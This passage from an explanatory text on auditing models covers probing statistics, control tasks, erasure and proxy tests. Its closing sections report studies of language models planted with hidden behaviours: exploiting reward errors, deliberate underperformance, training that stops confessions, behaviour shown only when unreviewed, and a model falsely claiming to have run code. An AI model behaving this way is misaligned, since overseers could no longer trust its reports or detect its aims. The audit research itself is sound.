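The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Each is multiplied by the standard deviation of a single guess, calculated at 50% accuracy for the 1.96 and 53% for the 0.84. With 2,200 examples, an attacker that guesses at random will score within about 2.1 points of 50% in 95% of tests. An attacker with a true accuracy of 53% will score above 52.1% in about 80% of tests.

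| Attacker's true accuracy | Test examples, one attacker | Test examples, five attackers with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 290 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,170 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 3,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 29,200 |

Halving the signal roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The formula assumes the examples are independent, so 2,200 tweets by 100 people provide less evidence than 2,200 tweets by 2,200 people.

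### Control tasks

A high score can reflect what the attacker learned itself rather than what the model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model that turns each word in a sentence into a vector. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a fixed, randomly assigned part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

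| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it could have reached nearly all of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

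For a protected attribute, the equivalent is to give each person a random label. This matters when the same people appear in the attacker's training and test data, as in the experiment with meeting recordings. If everyone in the test data is new, memorising people can't help the attacker.

The random labels have to match the shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second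 control, so they had detected more than position.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own probe reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control assumes that success on random labels comes only from the probe, but a representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes the labels easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang suspected this of ELMo's first layer, which had slightly higher accuracy on the real task than the second layer but lower selectivity.

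An auditor also shouldn't choose attackers for their selectivity, which is more useful for interpreting a success. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by shrinking the probe, but a hidden feature may be in a form that only a large probe can decode.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first small block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. Each label takes as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total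 number of bits is the description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version that updates the probe after every example.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in two equal groups, so encoding their group labels without any other information takes 1,000 bits. With one representation, the probe takes 100 examples to learn the attribute, at 1 bit per label, and its loss is 0.5 bits per label after that. The description length is 100 + 900 × 0.5 = 550 bits. With another representation, the probe reaches the same loss only after 500 examples, so the description length is 500 + 500 × 0.5 = 750 bits. The probe's final accuracy could be the same in both cases.

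Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large neural network as the probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Description length, real labels | Description length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

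In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the real labels still had a much shorter description. Description lengths were also stable across ten probe designs, so the auditor doesn't have to search for a suitable probe size. A second method, which directly counts the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results.

The expected saving in description length can't exceed the mutual information between the representations and the labels, so a reliable saving proves that the representations contain information about the labels. A long description doesn't prove that this information is absent, because an encoder that makes a feature hard to learn also lengthens the description.

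Neither method fixes the problem of a feature that correlates with the task. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that a probe may use task features even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. If the task feature separates those examples correctly, giving it some weight widens the margin. Balancing the data on the task label removes the overall correlation, but the correlation may remain among the few examples nearest the line.

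### Erasing the feature

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a feature by removing the feature from the internal states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this on BERT with five grammatical properties of words and a sixth property, the type of name, such as a person or a place. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then let BERT predict words from the edited states. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its original accuracy was high. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

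| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

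A probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common answer, but erasing that information from BERT did no harm. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, erasing it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by erasing the property, though six are too few to measure a correlation well.

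The control matters most in the first row, where removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final layer. Performance recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had also removed other useful information.

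Erasing a concept can make a classifier seem to rely on it when it doesn't, if the concept correlates with the task. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* started with classifiers that didn't use a concept, because all their training examples had the same value of it. Erasing the concept should therefore have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the erased concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". After enough rounds of erasure, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for erasing. The probes had picked up task features, so the erasure deleted those too. Stopping the erasure early could even create reliance on the concept. On synthetic text, an edited classifier responded more to a change in the concept than the original had.

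The auditor can check for this by running the same erasure on a model known not to use the feature. If that model's decisions change just as much, the erasure doesn't show whether the audited model relies on the feature.

Erasure can also miss a feature that the model relies on. The method finds directions with a linear classifier, so it can't remove a feature that such a classifier can't detect, and a model trained against a linear adversary may hide features of this kind. The model may also have used the feature in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suspect for phrase boundaries. If the auditor measures only accuracy, new errors and new correct answers can cancel out, so it is better to count how many decisions changed. The two-headed test of the face classifiers counted changed decisions after swapping a gender term, although it made the swap in an approximation of the network.

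### Editing the input or the intermediate product

An auditor can also test whether a model relies on a feature by changing that feature in the input and keeping everything else fixed. This requires no access to internal states, but it is often hard to change only the feature. For example, rewriting a tweet in another dialect may also change its tone. If the decision changes, the tone could be responsible, and if it doesn't, the rewrite may have left some of the original dialect in place. As a control, the auditor can rewrite other tweets equally heavily without changing their dialect.

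When clean edits are impossible, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proposes comparing accuracy on the examples where the usual correlation fails. If most positive tweets in the training data come from one group, these are the other group's positive tweets and the first group's negative ones. The *spuriousness score* is

|1 − (model's accuracy on these examples) / (clean model's accuracy on them)|

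where the clean model has trained on only one group. If the audited model gets 60% right and the clean model 75%, the score is 0.2. On synthetic text, where the researchers could make clean edits, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of those edits.

The score gives some evidence on the question the tweet experiments left open. On the race-labelled tweets and another set labelled by gender, adversarial training did not significantly lower the score compared with ordinary training. If the ordinary classifiers relied on race or gender, the adversarially trained ones probably still did. The evidence is indirect because the clean model's training data differ from the other classifiers' data in more than the correlation.

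If a model produces an intermediate image or text, the auditor can paraphrase, compress or corrupt it before the next stage. Noise and JPEG compression ruined CycleGAN's reconstructions, but damage alone may show only that the next stage is fragile. Paraphrasing can also miss a code based on meaning, such as which items the packing model tried first, because it destroys only codes based on formatting or word choice. A targeted change is more informative. When researchers inserted a wrong symbol into a coin-flip solution, or a wrong value into a hidden running total, they could predict the answer that a model reading the text would give.

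Attribution scores estimate how much each input contributed to an output. They cannot replace these tests, because they can fall even when the model's decisions do not change.

### Proxies among the inputs

Even if a model never receives the attribute, its other inputs may reveal it. Lenders in the United States often look for such proxies by checking which inputs correlate with race or sex, then sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a stricter test and a way to adjust the inputs that fail it. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

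An average measure such as correlation can miss an input that reveals the group only at certain values. Sharma's test divides each input's values into regions and finds the region where the group makes up the largest share. The input counts as a proxy if that share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times the region must multiply the odds of membership. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the odds are 1 to 4. With B = 19 they become 19 to 4, so T is 83%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group with half the population and 614 for a group with 3%, so proxies for small groups would rarely fail the test.

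Sharma compared the test with five average measures on simulated data with this 20% group. The table shows two of these measures for inputs of similar strength, just below the threshold.

| Simulated input | Largest group share | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Group concentrated in one middle range | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare yes/no value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

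Only the new test gave the three inputs similar scores.

Sharma then applied it to the 1994 US census data with B = 19, using a lower confidence limit so that small categories wouldn't fail by chance. "Husband" identified men and "wife" identified women. Birth in Jamaica or Haiti identified Black people, and birth in countries such as China, India or the Philippines identified Asian and Pacific Islander people. Mutual information would have ranked birth in the United States above birth in any of these countries for Asian and Pacific Islander people, but only because people born in the United States were less likely to belong to that group.

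A value can also fail the test when most people with it are outside the group. Birth in the Dominican Republic failed even though only 20% of people born there were in the category "other race". The threshold was 14% because that category makes up 0.8% of the population. Whether a lender should treat this value as a proxy depends on B, which Sharma leaves the lender to choose. The test also doesn't account for why an input predicts repayment. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group.

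Lenders usually don't know applicants' race and estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in the estimates pull a group's apparent share of every region towards its share of the population. If the estimator gives members of the group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have only 86%. Sharma corrects the threshold for this, but the correction fails for an input that the estimator uses, such as a postcode.

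Instead of deleting a proxy, Sharma adds a correction to it:

adjusted input = original input + g(other inputs)

Training chooses the function g to make the largest group share small without changing the input too much. Training uses group labels, but the finished function doesn't need them. In simulations, every proxy passed the test after the adjustment. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68–90% of the accuracy that deleting the proxy would have removed.

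Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data from 2018, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The input was education and the group was "some other race alone", 11.7% of the population. Education failed at B = 3, because this group made up at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma and the threshold was 28%. (At B = 19 the threshold would be 72%, and education would pass easily.)

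| Version of education | Largest group share | Gain in AUROC over deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| Adjusted by a neural network | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Adjusted by boosted trees | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| With strong random noise | 0.20 | 0.000 |

These results measure the adjusted input by itself, but the income model also receives the other inputs. A sufficiently flexible model could compute g from them, subtract it from the adjusted input and recover the original. Together, the inputs therefore contain exactly as much information about the group as before. The adjustment has hidden the association from tests that examine one input at a time, and the model may have kept some of its accuracy by undoing the adjustment.

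Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single inputs and that several inputs together may reveal a group. In the coin-flip example, each bit would pass the test even though the two together determine the attribute. An auditor should therefore also train attackers on all the inputs at once, before and after any adjustment. Showing that a model uses a proxy still requires an edit or an erasure.

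### Language models with planted behaviours

When an audit finds nothing, it helps to know how often the same methods find something that is there. Researchers can measure this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in a 2025 exercise detected a model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in its reward. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

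AuditBench automates such exercises. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or praising only researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then collected prompts that made the models confess, and trained the models to stop confessing. One method only trained them to imitate answers without a confession, while the other also penalised the original confessions.

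The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
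| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than conversation alone. Agents often failed to use them, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. Tools could also mislead the agent. For example, models that the agent pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

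The agents' success depended as much on how the model had learned its behaviour as on the tools they used. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51% of investigations when models had learned the behaviour from documents and then imitated answers that did not confess to it, but in 22% when models had learned it from conversations and training had penalised confessions. On this hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and tools that inspect internal states lowered it on average. Penalising confessions elicited by one set of prompts therefore also made the behaviour harder to find by other means.

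These rates probably don't apply directly to real audits. A planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually, and a more capable agent might do better. Every model also had a behaviour to find, and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ask instead how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They planted five behaviours, such as leaving out obvious risks, in copies of Qwen3-8B. The behaviours appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Five control models never showed them, but ten prompting attacks drew out the behaviours equally often from both sets of models.

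The researchers then trained each model for 100 steps on blatant examples of the behaviour, without the prompt that triggered it, and updated only a random 5% of the parameters. The models with the planted behaviour learned it faster than their controls in all five cases. Neither model learned the behaviour when far fewer parameters were updated, and both learned it when all of them were. Like description length, the method measures how much training it takes to bring out a feature or behaviour.

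The test also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters in a small add-on, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours.

The auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour in advance. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B they were based on, using examples that were merely related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so this result may overstate the method's sensitivity. Because related examples were enough, a positive result may indicate a similar behaviour rather than the suspected one. The researchers haven't compared the method with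 others in a realistic audit.

### When every test finds nothing

A recovery test can prove that the information is present, but not that it is absent. Testing on more examples doesn't solve this. If an attacker scores 50% on 2,200 examples, its true accuracy is probably below about 52%, but a different attacker might score higher.

An auditor can still measure which signals the attackers would have found. One way is to add the attribute to copies of the representations in several known forms, such as a single direction or the exclusive-or of two numbers, and weaken each signal until the attackers miss it. If they find every planted signal that allows the attribute to be predicted with at least 53% accuracy, their failure on the real model is evidence against signals of those forms and strengths, but it is little evidence about other forms.

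Proving that a feature is absent requires a limit on how well any possible attacker could recover it. Such a limit can be calculated for encoders built as normalizing flows, which is a restricted design, but only if the developers know how common each input is.
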